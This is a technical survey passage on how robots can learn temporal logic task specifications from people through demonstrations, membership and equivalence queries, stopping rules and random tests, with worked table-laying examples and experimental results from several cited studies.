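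The study had no control group that gave five demonstrations or judged random executions. It therefore shows that people can teach a small task this way, but not whether the chosen questions taught the robot more than the same people could have taught it by demonstrating. The participants also had a reference setting to compare with, so the assumption of perfect labels was easier to meet than it would be at home.

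### Asking for a demonstration instead

The robot in the 2020 study always received two demonstrations and then asked three questions. Shah's doctoral thesis, *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks* (2021), develops models that let a robot choose at each point whether to ask for another demonstration or for a verdict, by estimating which would refine its belief most. The thesis compares several measures of informativeness and varies how much the simulated teacher selects demonstrations for their teaching value. When the robot could choose the type of input, it converged on the true task even with a teacher who did not select demonstrations this way.

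The two-formula example shows why the teacher's selectivity matters. If φ₂ is the target, three of the executions that the table-laying robot can perform are acceptable: the bowl alone, the bowl then the plate, and the plate then the bowl. Only the last also satisfies φ₁. A person who always lays the plate first will demonstrate that execution whichever formula is the target, so the robot should expect to learn nothing from another demonstration. If the person picks among the acceptable executions at random, the robot gains 0.35 bits on average from a demonstration. If they avoid laying the plate first when φ₂ is the target, it gains the full 0.88 bits. The robot also gains 0.88 bits by asking any of these teachers for a verdict on the bowl alone, so that question is the safer choice when it doesn't know which kind of teacher it has.

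Demonstrations are better when the robot knows very little, because they can provide more than the one bit a verdict is limited to. In the earlier 16-drawer example, a robot that opens one drawer per execution may need 15 verdicts, while a single demonstration reveals the right drawer. This suggests starting with demonstrations and moving to questions once the remaining formulas differ mainly on executions the person wouldn't think to show.

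Shah describes modelling how people teach as an open problem. A robot that overestimates how selective its teacher is will infer too much from a demonstration. For example, if it assumes that the person would have skipped an unnecessary plate, it will treat one demonstration of p then b as proof that the plate is required.

### Candidates without weights

No system from 2025 or 2026 seems to extend this approach directly by choosing questions from a weighted belief over formulas. The closest is Roy and Huang's learner, which keeps an unweighted set of candidates and compares its current hypothesis with one alternative at a time. It doesn't estimate how likely an execution is to be acceptable, so it can't look for the execution whose probability is closest to one half.

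The learner still needs few questions. Roy and Huang tested it on 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher, and it found all 36 when it compared its hypothesis with every rival. After ten initial labelled traces, this took an average of 6.2 more questions when any trace was possible and 2.5 when an environment restricted the traces. The learner searches millions of formulas without a template, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the three questions at the dinner table.

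The two learners also start with opposite preferences. Roy and Huang's learner tries smaller formulas first, so after p then b it would start from a loose formula such as F b. The belief in the 2020 paper gives more weight to formulas with more clauses, such as ones that require the plate and forbid the fork. If the learner can ask until one task is left, the starting preference affects only the number of questions. A robot that has to act after three answers may still be following that preference, so it could leave out a required plate if it uses Roy and Huang's learner, or fetch an unwanted one if it uses the 2020 paper's.

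## When the learner may stop asking

The robot in Shah and colleagues' user study stopped after three questions because the researchers had fixed that number in advance, whether or not the answers had settled the task. A learner without a fixed budget needs another reason to stop:

- **Only one candidate remains**, counting equivalent formulas as one. If the target was among the candidates and every answer was correct, this formula is exactly right.
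- **The belief is concentrated**, meaning that one candidate has most of the weight. The chance of error is then the weight of all the others, provided that the weights were sensible to begin with.
- **The current formula passes random tests**, meaning that it agrees with the person's labels on a series of random executions. It then probably classifies most executions of that kind correctly, even if the target was never a candidate.

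### A concentrated belief

Tiwari and colleagues' learner stops asking questions once the entropy of its belief falls below a threshold. They count a *false positive* when the learner asks a question although its program is already correct, and a *false negative* when it doesn't ask although its program is wrong. A lower threshold gives fewer false negatives but more false positives.

Entropy is a slightly awkward measure here because it also depends on how the rivals share their weight. If the leading candidate has 90% of the weight, the chance of error is 10%, but the entropy is 0.47 bits with a single rival and 1.47 bits when a thousand rivals share the other 10% equally.

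*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) describes a system that learns programs from examples of inputs and outputs. A language model supplies both the candidate programs and their initial weights. The system stops asking as soon as one group of equivalent programs has more than half the weight. No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs always agree, so the system treats programs as equivalent if they agree on a fixed sample of inputs.

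With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, the table-laying robot would still ask about "b, p" first and, after a "yes", about the bowl alone. If the person accepts both, candidate 4 has two thirds of the remaining weight and candidate 1 has one third, so the learner returns candidate 4 instead of asking a third question. This reduces the average number of questions from 1.8 to 1.5, but someone whose target is candidate 1 gets a robot that never lays a fork.

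Chan and Cotterell prove that their rule returns the wrong candidate exactly when some candidate with a larger initial weight than the target agrees with every answer so far. Candidate 4 started with twice the weight of candidate 1, and no question had separated them. They also prove that if each candidate is the target as often as its initial weight implies, the returned candidate's final weight is the exact probability that it is the target. Real weights may not meet this condition, and in their experiments, poorly calibrated weights from the language model limited the system's accuracy.

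### Comparing the current formula with every rival

Roy and Huang's learner has no weights, so it stops by elimination. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) sets the same condition for a learner of programs, which has to continue until the remaining programs are indistinguishable. Roy and Huang's learner works like this:

1. The teacher labels ten initial traces.
2. The program builds formulas in order of size, starting from propositions and their negations and combining smaller formulas with operators. It keeps those that agree with every label.
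3. A smallest consistent formula becomes the *current formula*.
4. The program compares the current formula with the other candidates, its *rivals*, one at a time. If it finds no distinguishing trace, the two are equivalent and it discards the rival without a question.
5. If it finds one, the teacher labels it. The label refutes either the current formula or the rival. If it refutes the current formula, the rival takes its place. The program then deletes every formula that disagrees with the label and starts a new round of comparisons.
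6. When a whole round produces no question, the program adds the formulas of the next size and repeats the process, up to a size limit.

The size of a formula is its number of operators and propositions, with ¬p counted as one, so F b has size 2.

In one of the paper's examples, a service robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next. At one point the current formula is G(pickup → F X deliver), which requires only that some delivery follow every pickup. The rival is the target, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). The learner shows a run with two pickups in a row and then a delivery. The teacher rejects the run, so the target becomes the current formula. The learner still has to compare the target with the remaining rivals before it can stop.

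Suppose the searched class contains the target, every answer is correct, and the program always finds a distinguishing trace when one exists. Roy and Huang prove that the learner then asks at most N − 1 questions after the initial sample, where N is the number of inequivalent formulas in the class, and ends with a formula equivalent to the target.

Each question in the loop concerns a trace on which the current formula and a rival disagree, so either answer eliminates one of them and every formula equivalent to it. After at most N − 1 such questions, one group of equivalent formulas is left, and it contains the target because correct answers never eliminate the target. The same argument holds for equivalence relative to an environment, which usually makes N smaller.

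### Between log₂ N and N − 1

The theorem allows N − 1 questions, whereas the worst-case minimum given earlier is log₂ N, rounded up. For the 20 tasks that the template allows after p then b, these figures are 19 and five. Sometimes N − 1 questions are unavoidable, as in the example of the 16 drawers. Angluin describes a majority-vote strategy that needs only about log₂ N questions, but these are equivalence queries, and they may be about sets that no formula in the class describes.

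Roy and Huang's experiments come much closer to the minimum. They used 20 targets on free traces, where any combination of three propositions can hold at each step, and 16 targets in environments such as the simulated taxi and office. They ran each target five times with a program as the teacher. When the learner compared all rivals, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs, whichever of four comparison orders it used.

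The table gives the average number of labelled traces per run, including the initial sample, with the range in brackets.

| Size of target | Labels, free traces | Formulas generated, free traces | log₂ of that number | Labels, environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6 (10–13) | 200 | 7.6 | 8.7 (5–11) |
| 3 | 11.4 (10–13) | 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.5 (7–13) |
| 5 | 15.7 (10–20) | 55,800 | 15.8 | 14.0 (9–21) |
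| 6 | 18.6 (14–22) | 536,000 | 19.0 | 18.4 (17–19) |
| 7 | 20.9 (13–32) | 3,944,000 | 21.9 | – |

For the larger targets on free traces, the number of labels is close to log₂ of the number of formulas. If all 3.9 million formulas were inequivalent, the theorem's upper bound would be almost 3.9 million questions. The bound is this high because it counts only one formula and its equivalents as eliminated per question, while a typical label eliminates a large share of the version space. The match with log₂ shouldn't be taken too literally, since many of the generated formulas are equivalent to one another and the first ten traces are random.

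Over all sizes, the learner used an average of 16.2 labels on free traces and 12.5 in environments. Subtracting the ten initial traces gives the 6.2 and 2.5 further questions mentioned earlier. The 2.5 is probably too low, because some environment runs used only five labels in total. Their initial samples must have contained fewer than ten different traces, presumably because random actions produced the same trace more than once.

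Choosing rivals so that each question splits the version space evenly made little difference. On free traces, it lowered the average number of labels from 16.2 to 15.7, a reduction of 3% overall, or about 8% of the questions after the initial sample. Each label already removes so many formulas that careful selection has little room to improve the result.

Computing time and memory will probably run out before the teacher's patience does. For targets of size 7, a run took about eight seconds. Raising the size limit by one step increased this to about 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. An alternative version finds candidates with a logic solver and needs less memory, but it is slow to finish. In 16 runs with higher size limits, it had already found the right formula every time, but only two runs finished within ten minutes. The solver can encode the same formula in many ways, and the program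 has to exclude all of them before it can conclude that no rival formula is left.

### Giving up after three rivals

A learner could save time by comparing the current formula with only a few rivals. Roy and Huang tried a rule that looks at the three highest-ranked rivals and stops refining at the current size limit if none of them leads to a question. The order of the rivals then matters a great deal:

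| Order of rivals | Targets found, free traces (100 runs) | Average labels | Targets found, environments (80 runs) | Average labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest first | 92 | 15.5 | 40 | 8.7 |
| Most similar behaviour first | 64 | 13.5 | 40 | 8.6 |
| Least similar behaviour first | 100 | 16.1 | 41 | 9.5 |
| Most even split first | 100 | 15.7 | 64 | 10.6 |

Every failure occurred because none of the three rivals led to a question, although other candidates still disagreed with the current formula. Starting with the most similar rivals is the worst choice on free traces because the most similar formulas are often the same formula written differently. Environments make many more formulas equivalent, so even a good order can start with three rivals equivalent to the current formula.

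The rule also saves the teacher little time. Comparing all rivals took at most 2.5 more labels on average on free traces and at most 3.8 more in environments. A computer can settle most of the skipped comparisons without asking anyone.

### Sixty clean tests

Random testing ignores the rivals. The learner fixes its formula, draws random traces and asks the person to label them. Suppose the formula misclassifies a fraction ε of the traces from this source. A single random trace misses the error with probability 1 − ε, so P independent traces all miss it with probability

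(1 − ε)ᴾ ≤ e^(−εP)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of passing a bad formula, gives

ε = ln(1/δ)/P

With 60 tests and δ = 0.05, the error bound is ln(20)/60, or 0.05. A formula that is wrong on more than 5% of traces therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing 60 tests, which is what "5% error at 95% confidence" means here. Reducing the bound to 1% at the same confidence takes 300 tests.

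Angluin recommended random tests in 1988 as a practical substitute for asking an expert whether a formula is exactly right. If a test fails, the learner can correct the formula and test again, but each new round gives a bad formula another chance to pass. Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2018), in *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries*, calculate how many tests this requires. They learn sets of if-then rules about a domain. They allow a risk of δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second, and so on, so that the total stays below δ. It is then enough to run

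(1/ε)(i + ln(1/δ))

tests in round i. With ε and δ both at 0.05, this means 80 tests in the first round and 160 in the fifth, or up to 600 over five rounds.

Few people would answer that many questions, although a program can. In one of Borchmann and colleagues' experiments, which used data about 101 animals, lowering ε from 1/100 to 1/10,000 raised the number of questions from about 60,000 to 53 million.

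Roy and Huang ran random tests on the formulas from the runs that stopped after three rivals. The free traces averaged five steps, with random propositions at each step. In environments, the program took random actions for ten steps on average. No correct formula failed a test. The table shows how many wrong formulas the tests caught.

| | Wrong formulas | Caught within 60 tests | Caught within 300 tests |
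|---|---|---|---|
| Free traces | 44 | 44 | – |
| Environments | 135 | 3 | 21 |

The poor result in environments is consistent with the guarantee. The wrong formulas that the tests missed erred on at most 0.2% of random runs, well below the 5% it allows. At that error rate, 60 tests have at most an 11% chance of finding a mistake, and a 95% chance would take about 1,500 tests. The rate is so low because an agent that wanders at random seldom does anything on which the formulas disagree. Borchmann and colleagues point out that if acceptable cases are rare enough, even a description that rejects everything has a tiny error rate.

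A formula with a low error rate on random runs may therefore still work badly for planning. A planner looks for runs the formula accepts, and if the formula wrongly accepts a shortcut, the planner may take it every time. The learner could draw its tests from the runs the robot would perform, although those runs change whenever the formula does.

If the target is in the searched class, comparing all rivals also takes only a handful of questions rather than 60, and it leaves no error on traces that can occur. The case for random tests is stronger when the target may not be in the class.

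### Hints

Roy and Huang's learner can also ask the teacher for a hint in words. It first asks whether something happens that shouldn't, something required is missing, events are in the wrong order, a task is unfinished, or something happens too often or too rarely. Each of these problems corresponds to a family of formulas. If the teacher says yes to one, the learner asks for the requirement itself, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", which a translator would turn into a formula. In the experiments, the learner receives this formula directly.

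The learner can use a hint for *ranking* or *pruning*. Ranking only changes the order in which the learner compares rivals. With pruning, it first searches the formulas that fit the hint and looks at others only if none of those agrees with the labels. The table shows the results when the learner compared all rivals.

| Hint | Labels, free traces | Targets found (100 runs) | Labels, environments | Targets found (80 runs) |
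|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 100 | 12.5 | 80 |
| Correct kind of problem, ranking | 16.0 | 100 | 12.4 | 80 |
| Correct kind of problem, pruning | 14.6 | 100 | 10.5 | 80 |
| Wrong kind of problem, ranking | 15.7 | 100 | 12.6 | 80 |
| Wrong kind of problem, pruning | 13.7 | 74 | 8.8 | 43 |
| Wrong requirement, pruning | 15.1 | 58 | – | – |

Correct hints with pruning reduced the number of labels by 10% on free traces and 16% in environments. These averages understate the benefit because the simulated teacher had a hint about the kind of problem for only half of the free targets and answered "unsure" for the rest. Correct requirements saved a similar amount, about two labels per run, on the targets that had one.

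A wrong hint can exclude the target specification if the learner uses it to prune candidates, but the learner can still identify the target if it uses the hint to rank them. When a wrong hint excludes the target, the learner may ask fewer questions than it would with a correct hint, so a short dialogue doesn't show that the learner found the right specification.

Suppose someone would accept any table with a bowl on it, but says out of habit that a plate is required. Pruning leaves candidates 2 and 3. The learner asks about b then p, the person accepts it, and the learner returns candidate 2. It never asks about the bowl alone, because both remaining candidates reject that execution.

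Some of the failures in the experiment are less serious than this. In one, the target was G F a and the wrong hint was F a. The hint excludes the target only because G F a accepts the empty trace and F a rejects it. The learner returned F G a, which differs from the target only on that trace. Roy and Huang deliberately chose wrong requirements that were as close to right as possible, and they don't report how many of the 42 failures were equally harmless. Even so, it seems better to use hints only for ranking by default, unless the person is very sure of the requirement.

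### When the target isn't a candidate

Angluin assumes that the learner's language has an expression for the target, and Roy and Huang's theorem requires the same assumption. In practice, a size limit can easily exclude the target. Roy and Huang always set the limit one above the target's size, which a real learner wouldn't know, so their perfect results don't cover cases where the limit excludes the target. Some tasks, such as "wipe the table an even number of times", have no LTLf formula of any size, although a two-state DFA can express this one.

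Take the earlier case of the person who wants a bowl and a plate in either order and no fork, which none of the four candidates describes. What the learner concludes depends on which executions the person has labelled:

| Labels | Candidates that remain |
|---|---|
| b: unacceptable; b, p: acceptable | 2 |
| p, b, f: unacceptable | 4 |
| p, b, f: unacceptable; b: unacceptable | none |

With the labels in either of the first two rows, one candidate remains and the learner stops with a wrong formula. Candidate 2 is wrong because it allows forks, and candidate 4 because it allows a bowl without a plate. With the labels in the last row, the version space is empty, which shows that something is wrong. The learner could then search larger formulas and find F b ∧ F p ∧ G ¬f, which has size 8.

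Each comparison the learner asks about always leaves one of the two formulas in the version space, so only a label from the initial sample or from the random tests at the end can empty it.

How well random tests work depends on how many traces the mistake affects. Candidate 2 is wrong on six of the robot's 16 traces, the ones that use all three objects, so five random tests have a 90% chance of exposing it. Candidate 4 is wrong only on the trace that uses the bowl alone, and it takes 47 random tests to have a 95% chance of catching that. A planner that minimises effort would choose that trace. It may be more efficient to show the person the robot's planned trace and a few close variants, alongside the random ones.

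A larger class is less likely to lack the target, but when it does, the problem can take longer to detect, because millions of formulas will include some that fit almost any short list of labels. Borchmann and colleagues instead define what the learner should return when no exact description exists. Their learner looks for the strictest set of if-then rules that still permits everything the domain permits. There is always one such set, because combining two sets of these rules gives another. The four table-laying candidates don't have this property, since candidates 2 and 4 both accept everything the person accepts and neither is stricter than the other.

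An empty version space doesn't prove that the target is missing from the class, because the space can also end up empty if a single mistaken answer eliminates the target.

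## Exact learning with a human teacher

A learner that chooses among candidate formulas can't succeed if the target isn't one of them. L*, the algorithm in Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), needs no candidates. It assumes only that some DFA accepts exactly the acceptable traces, and it always finds the smallest such DFA. But the teacher must answer membership queries about single traces and equivalence queries about whole DFAs without error, and must give a counterexample whenever a DFA is wrong.

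### How L* works

L* keeps its labels in an *observation table*. Each row stands for the beginning of a trace and each column for an ending. Each cell holds the label of the trace formed by joining its row's beginning to its column's ending. If two beginnings get different labels with the same ending, they can't lead to the same state of the DFA. The upper rows are for the *access strings*, the beginnings that L* uses to reach states. The lower rows extend each access string by one step.

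The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It fills the empty cells by asking membership queries.
2. It checks that the table is *closed*, meaning that every lower row has the same labels as some upper row. If a lower row matches none of them, it reveals a new state, and L* moves it to the upper part.
3. It checks that the table is *consistent*, meaning that if two access strings have the same row, adding the same step to both gives matching rows again. If the new rows differ, L* adds a column for the ending that separates the two access strings.
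4. Once the table is closed and consistent, L* builds a DFA with one state for each different upper row. This is its *conjecture*, and it asks the teacher whether the conjecture is exactly right.
5. If the teacher returns a counterexample, L* adds it and all its beginnings to the access strings.

Suppose the target is candidate 3, which requires a bowl with the plate placed before it, and the robot puts down one object per step from an unlimited supply of plates, bowls and forks. Here pb means "p then b", and ε is the trace with no steps.

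L* starts with ε as its only access string and its only ending. It asks about ε, p, b and f, and all four are unacceptable. Since all the rows are the same, the first conjecture is a DFA with one state that rejects everything. The teacher returns pb as a counterexample. (A person who has already demonstrated p then b has supplied this trace in advance.)

The access strings are now ε, p and pb. The rows for ε and p match because neither trace is acceptable. But adding b to each gives b, which is unacceptable, and pb, which is acceptable. The table is therefore inconsistent, so L* adds the ending b. The next conjecture has three states and accepts every trace in which a bowl follows a plate at some point. This is F(p ∧ F b), the formula that differs from candidate 3 only on traces with a second bowl. The teacher returns the shortest counterexample, bpb.

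L* adds b, bp and bpb to the access strings. Now ε and b have matching rows, but adding p to each gives p and bp, whose rows differ: pb is acceptable and bpb is not. L* adds the ending pb, and the upper part then contains four different rows:

| Beginning | Acceptable as it stands | Acceptable after adding b | Acceptable after adding pb | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | no | no | yes | waiting for the plate |
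| p | no | yes | yes | waiting for the bowl |
| pb | yes | yes | yes | finished |
| b | no | no | no | failed |

The other 15 rows each repeat one of these four. The third conjecture is the correct DFA, and the teacher says so.

By this point L* has 45 different labels, two of which came with the counterexamples. Some labels are redundant because the access strings bp and bpb lead to the same failed state as b. Kyoto University's lecture slides *Learning with queries* give another example of this redundancy, in which six access strings lead to four states. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire later published a rule that takes from each counterexample only the ending that exposes the mistake. Their rule needs only the four access strings in the table. These and their one-step extensions make 13 rows, and with three endings the table has 39 cells. Eight cells repeat a trace that appears elsewhere,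 which leaves 31 labels.

### Thirty-one labels against two

A learner that knows the target is one of the four table-laying candidates needs at most two labels if it first asks about placing only the bowl. L* needs 31 labels and three equivalence queries to learn the same task. The robot has only one plate, one bowl and one fork, so it can't perform 19 of those 31 traces, and a person may have no opinion about what a second bowl would mean. The robot can produce only 16 traces, so labelling them all would take about half as many labels as L* needs.

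L* needs the extra labels because it assumes so little about the task. A DFA with four states and three possible steps has 12 transitions, each with four possible destinations, and any of its states may accept, which gives 2²⁸ descriptions. Even after merging those that describe the same task, tens of millions of tasks remain, and identifying some of them takes about 25 yes-or-no labels. L* therefore uses fairly few labels for a problem this large. The four-candidate learner asks fewer questions because someone has already ruled out almost all the possible tasks.

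### The query bound and its limits

The number of questions L* asks is polynomial in the size of the DFA. Let n be the number of states in the smallest correct DFA, k the number of possible steps, and m the length of the longest counterexample. Each wrong conjecture leads to at least one new state, so there are at most n − 1 wrong conjectures. L* adds an ending only when it separates two rows that used to match, so there are at most n endings. The access strings number at most n + m(n − 1), because each of the n − 1 counterexamples adds at most m of them and closing the table adds at most n − 1 to the original one. Each access string has k extensions, so the number of labels is at most

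(k + 1)(n + m(n − 1))n

In the example, n is 4 and k and m are both 3, so the bound is 208 and the run used 45.

For temporal logic, k can be very large, because each new proposition doubles the number of possible steps if any combination of propositions can hold at a step. L* needs a row for each possible step after every access string. With the leaner rule, candidate 3 takes 12k − 5 labels. That is 31 labels for three possible steps, 91 for three propositions in any combination, and 12,283 for ten propositions in any combination, even though the formula uses only two of the ten.

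The number of states can be a bigger problem. Take the requirement that a bowl went down in the tenth-to-last step. LTLf can express this in fewer than 20 symbols. But because the trace could end at any point, a DFA has to keep track of whether a bowl went down in each of the last ten steps. This takes 1,024 states, and L* would need more than 3,000 labels even with only three kinds of step. In the worst case, the DFA for an LTLf formula can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, as Camacho and McIlraith (2019) note in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*.

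These numbers matter less when the teacher is a program, such as a server, that can easily answer thousands of queries. *LearnLib 10 Years Later* (2025) describes a software library for this kind of learning, in which the learner queries a running system and a separate procedure checks each conjecture. Camacho and McIlraith cite a 2017 project that used such learning to find several violations of the standard in implementations of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login.

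### Why formulas don't fit in the table

A short formula can describe a large DFA, so running the same procedure on formulas would be convenient, but L* depends on a fact about DFAs that has no counterpart for formulas. Two beginnings are equivalent if every ending gives both the same label. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the groups of equivalent beginnings are exactly the states of the smallest DFA. Fisman, in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, calls this correspondence the residuality property and says that learning algorithms typically rely on it. Because of this correspondence, a new row in the table proves that the DFA has another state, and the learner never has to remove that state.

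A set of labels cannot similarly prove that a formula contains an "until", because the same task may have several smallest formulas with different operators. For example, F G b and G F b both have three symbols and accept the same non-empty traces. Formulas also do not grow along with the table. The DFA for the conjecture F(p ∧ F b) differs from the target's by a single state, but the two formulas share almost no structure. Roy and Huang say that temporal logic needed its own learning methods because of this weaker link between behaviour and structure.

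Running L* and then translating the DFA into a formula still takes as many questions as learning the DFA, and some DFAs have no LTLf equivalent.

### Finding a new smallest formula after each counterexample

Camacho and McIlraith use only equivalence queries. Their learner proposes a smallest formula that agrees with all the counterexamples so far, and the teacher either accepts it or supplies another counterexample. If no formula of the current size agrees with the examples, the learner allows one more symbol. It has no examples at first, so it may begin with "p", which requires a plate at the first step. A teacher who wants candidate 3 could reply with p alone, which satisfies the formula but not candidate 3.

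To find each formula, the program writes the problem as constraints on true-or-false variables and gives them to a SAT solver, which looks for values that satisfy them all. Some variables record which operator each part of the formula has and which smaller parts it connects. Others record which parts have to hold at each step of each example. The constraints follow an *alternating automaton*, a machine that can require several things to hold at once. This automaton is the same size as the formula, so the program avoids building the doubly exponential DFA.

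Unacceptable examples are harder because the program has to establish that no run of the automaton accepts them. Camacho and McIlraith avoid this by using the formula's *dual*, which accepts exactly the traces the formula rejects. For example, the dual of F b is G ¬b. To ensure that F b rejects a trace with no bowl, the program requires G ¬b to accept it.

A program that was given the target played the teacher. For each proposal, it built DFAs for the two ways the proposal and the target could disagree, then searched them breadth-first for a counterexample. The table shows the results for six small targets over three propositions. N is "weak next", which also holds at the last step, and p R q means that q must hold up to and including the first step at which p holds, or throughout if p never does. The last column gives the size of a *characteristic sample*, a smallest set of labelled traces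 that determines the minimal DFA.

| Target | Acceptable counterexamples | Unacceptable counterexamples | Total | Characteristic sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X p | 1 | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| p ∧ X q | 2 | 5 | 7 | 29 |
| X(p ∧ q) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 42 |
| N(p ∧ q) | 5 | 6 | 11 | 29 |
| p U q | 3 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
| p R q | 3 | 3 | 6 | 22 |

Each run took half a second or less. In further tests with formulas of up to 11 symbols, including patterns from industry, the number of examples grew roughly in line with the size of the target formula. Computing time rose sharply for formulas with more than eight symbols.

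The comparison with DFAs favours formulas for two reasons that have little to do with the algorithm. The targets have at most four symbols, so a learner that tries small formulas first is bound to do well. A counterexample to a specific proposal also gives the learner more information than a label in a fixed sample. Camacho and McIlraith also prove an advantage that holds beyond these six targets. Their learner needs at most exponentially many queries in the size of the formula, whereas the bound for L* is doubly exponential. Their bound is exponential because each counterexample eliminates at least the formula just proposed, and there are only exponentially many formulas of a given size.

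The low totals understate the work for a human teacher. Every counterexample in the table answers an equivalence query, and each run ended with one more query. To teach N(p ∧ q), a person would have had to judge 12 formulas, find the mistake in 11 of them and recognise the last one as correct. The learner never asks the easier question of whether a given execution is acceptable. Camacho and McIlraith leave for future work other designs that could consider how much effort each query takes and whether the teacher can answer it.

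Another of their experiments, in which the learner worked from fixed examples with no teacher, shows why the last check matters. In a simulated workshop, four agents each shipped five orders in a particular sequence, and the learner had to tell one agent's runs from the others'. Most of the formulas it found had only three symbols. One that classified the runs perfectly meant that order 5 doesn't ship until a certain number of stacks are free. This happens to coincide with the agent's sequence in that workshop but doesn't describe it. A person who saw only that the formula succeeded on the available runs could easily accept it.

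### Growing a decision tree

In signal temporal logic, the learner has to find thresholds and time limits as well as operators. Linard and Tumova (2020) do this in *Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* by growing a decision tree as answers come in.

Each branching point in such a tree tests one simple property of a signal. For a robot that has to charge, the first test could be whether it reaches the charger within 30 seconds. Runs that fail go to a "reject" leaf. Runs that pass go to a second test, which rejects them if the robot ever enters the stairwell and accepts them otherwise. To get a formula, the program joins the tests along each path to an "accept" leaf with "and", then joins the paths with "or". Here the formula is "reaches the charger within 30 seconds and never enters the stairwell". If a new label contradicts a leaf, the program can replace that leaf with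 another test and keep the rest of the tree. In *Offline and Online Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Formulae Using Decision Trees*, Bombara and Belta (2021) developed this kind of updating for signals that arrive over time and applied it to faults in a car system and unusual behaviour at sea.

According to Roy and Huang, Linard and Tumova's learner generates its own signals for membership queries and tests its formula for equivalence by measuring a distance to the target. When the distance shows that the formula is wrong, the learner receives a labelled counterexample. Linard and Tumova report that the formula converges to the system's actual behaviour over time. They show this by experiment but don't prove it, and they present case studies inspired by mobile robots.

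The system under test answered these queries, and no person took part. Work on signal temporal logic usually uses "active" in this sense. Bartocci and colleagues define active mining as using the system, or a model of it, to generate new behaviours. A program also needs the target in some form to measure a distance to it, so it can't do this when the target exists only in someone's head. Linard's group did consider involving people. A master's thesis proposal at KTH, the Swedish university where the work took place, suggests building a version with a human expert and comparing it with the existing system to see whether the expert helps.

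### Labels that leave only one formula

A learner could avoid equivalence queries if a small set of labelled traces were enough to prove its conjecture right. A set of labelled traces *uniquely characterises* a formula within a class if every formula in the class that agrees with the labels is equivalent to it. Given such a set for its conjecture, the learner can ask the teacher to label each trace. If all the answers agree with the conjecture and the target is in the class, the conjecture is equivalent to the target.

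If the target can be any LTLf formula, no finite set of labelled traces can identify it exactly. For any trace outside the set, another LTLf formula gives the opposite verdict on that trace and agrees with the target on every other trace, so the labels can't distinguish the two formulas.

Smaller classes need far fewer labels, even when they contain infinitely many formulas. One such class contains tasks that require certain objects to be put down in a certain order and allow anything else before, after or in between. Three labels distinguish the task "a plate and later a bowl" from every other task in this class: pb is acceptable, while p alone and b alone are not. The first label rules out any requirement beyond a plate and then a bowl, and the other two rule out anything less. In general, a task with r required objects needs at most r + 1 labels: one for the required sequence, and one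 for each version with an object missing.

This also gives the robot a simple way to learn the task from a demonstration. It leaves out one step at a time and asks whether the result is still acceptable. Suppose the person demonstrates p, f, b. Leaving out the plate is unacceptable, so the plate is necessary. Leaving out the fork is fine, so the robot drops it. Leaving out the bowl as well is unacceptable. The robot has identified "a plate and later a bowl" exactly with three questions, and the person didn't have to judge a formula. A demonstration with n steps takes at most n questions.

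Fortin, Konev and colleagues studied much richer classes of formulas in *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries* (2022), built from "and", "next", "eventually" and "until", without negation. Not all of these formulas have characterising sets of polynomial size, but they identified natural classes that do. The formulas in these classes are path-shaped, meaning that one requirement follows another along a single line. They used the characterising sets to show that a learner can identify such formulas with polynomially many membership queries.

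The restriction to formulas without negation excludes a lot of what people want from robots. "No fork" isn't in the class, and neither is candidate 3, which forbids a bowl before the plate. The three labels above also fit candidate 2, which allows either order, so they identify the intended specification only if it belongs to the class. The result is still encouraging for tasks that consist of a list of things to do, because a person can judge a modest number of executions instead of judging formulas.

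### Doing without "is this exactly right?"

The main objection to exact learning with a human teacher is that people can't reliably answer equivalence queries, and a DFA with labelled arrows is no easier to judge than a formula. If a person says "yes" too early, the dialogue ends with the wrong task, and L* can't detect the mistake.

Without equivalence queries, a learner may need a very large number of membership queries. Suppose the only acceptable trace has ten steps, with three possible choices at each step. The smallest DFA has only 12 states, but the learner may have to ask about all 59,049 traces of that length, as in Angluin's example of a single binary string. A demonstration of the acceptable trace solves this problem, but it doesn't help correct a conjecture that accepts too many traces.

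One substitute is random testing, which Angluin recommended. Any disagreement between the conjecture and the teacher serves as a counterexample. In the L* run, the second conjecture wrongly accepts bpb. If the robot puts down five objects at random, the conjecture misclassifies 41 of the 243 possible sequences, or 17%, so 17 tests have a 95% chance of catching the mistake. Roy and Huang's tests on free traces went similarly well.

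Within 300 tests, random actions exposed all 15 wrong formulas in DoorKey, a small grid where the agent fetches a key to open a door, but only 6 of 105 in the simulated office and none of 15 in the taxi world. Random testing therefore suits small worlds where an agent acting at random soon does something relevant.

The person could instead let the robot work and object when it does something wrong. Shah and colleagues' participants similarly judged executions on a real table, but here the robot would choose runs that its current hypothesis accepts. Each objection supplies a counterexample, and people are used to giving feedback this way. L* needs at most n − 1 such corrections, as long as the person also answers its membership queries.

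But a robot that acts on its conjecture reveals only one type of mistake, which is allowing something unacceptable. It never does what the conjecture forbids, so its behavior doesn't show whether any of those things are acceptable. If it wrongly believes forks are banned, it will keep setting tables without them, and nobody watching has a reason to object unless they wanted a fork. Even the mistakes it can reveal may take a long time to appear. Under the second conjecture, a robot that takes the shortest route to an acceptable table always does p then b, which is harmless until something changes its plans. If the mistake concerns the stairwell, people learn of it from a fall.

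The third substitute is to compare the conjecture with rival formulas, as Roy and Huang do. This is close to L*, as their example of a service robot shows. The robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next. If L* learns this task, its first conjecture accepts every trace in which some delivery follows each pickup. The current formula at one point in Roy and Huang's run, G(pickup → F X deliver), describes the same task. L* then needs the teacher to find a counterexample, such as two pickups followed by a delivery. Roy and Huang's program constructs this trace itself, and the user only has to reject it.

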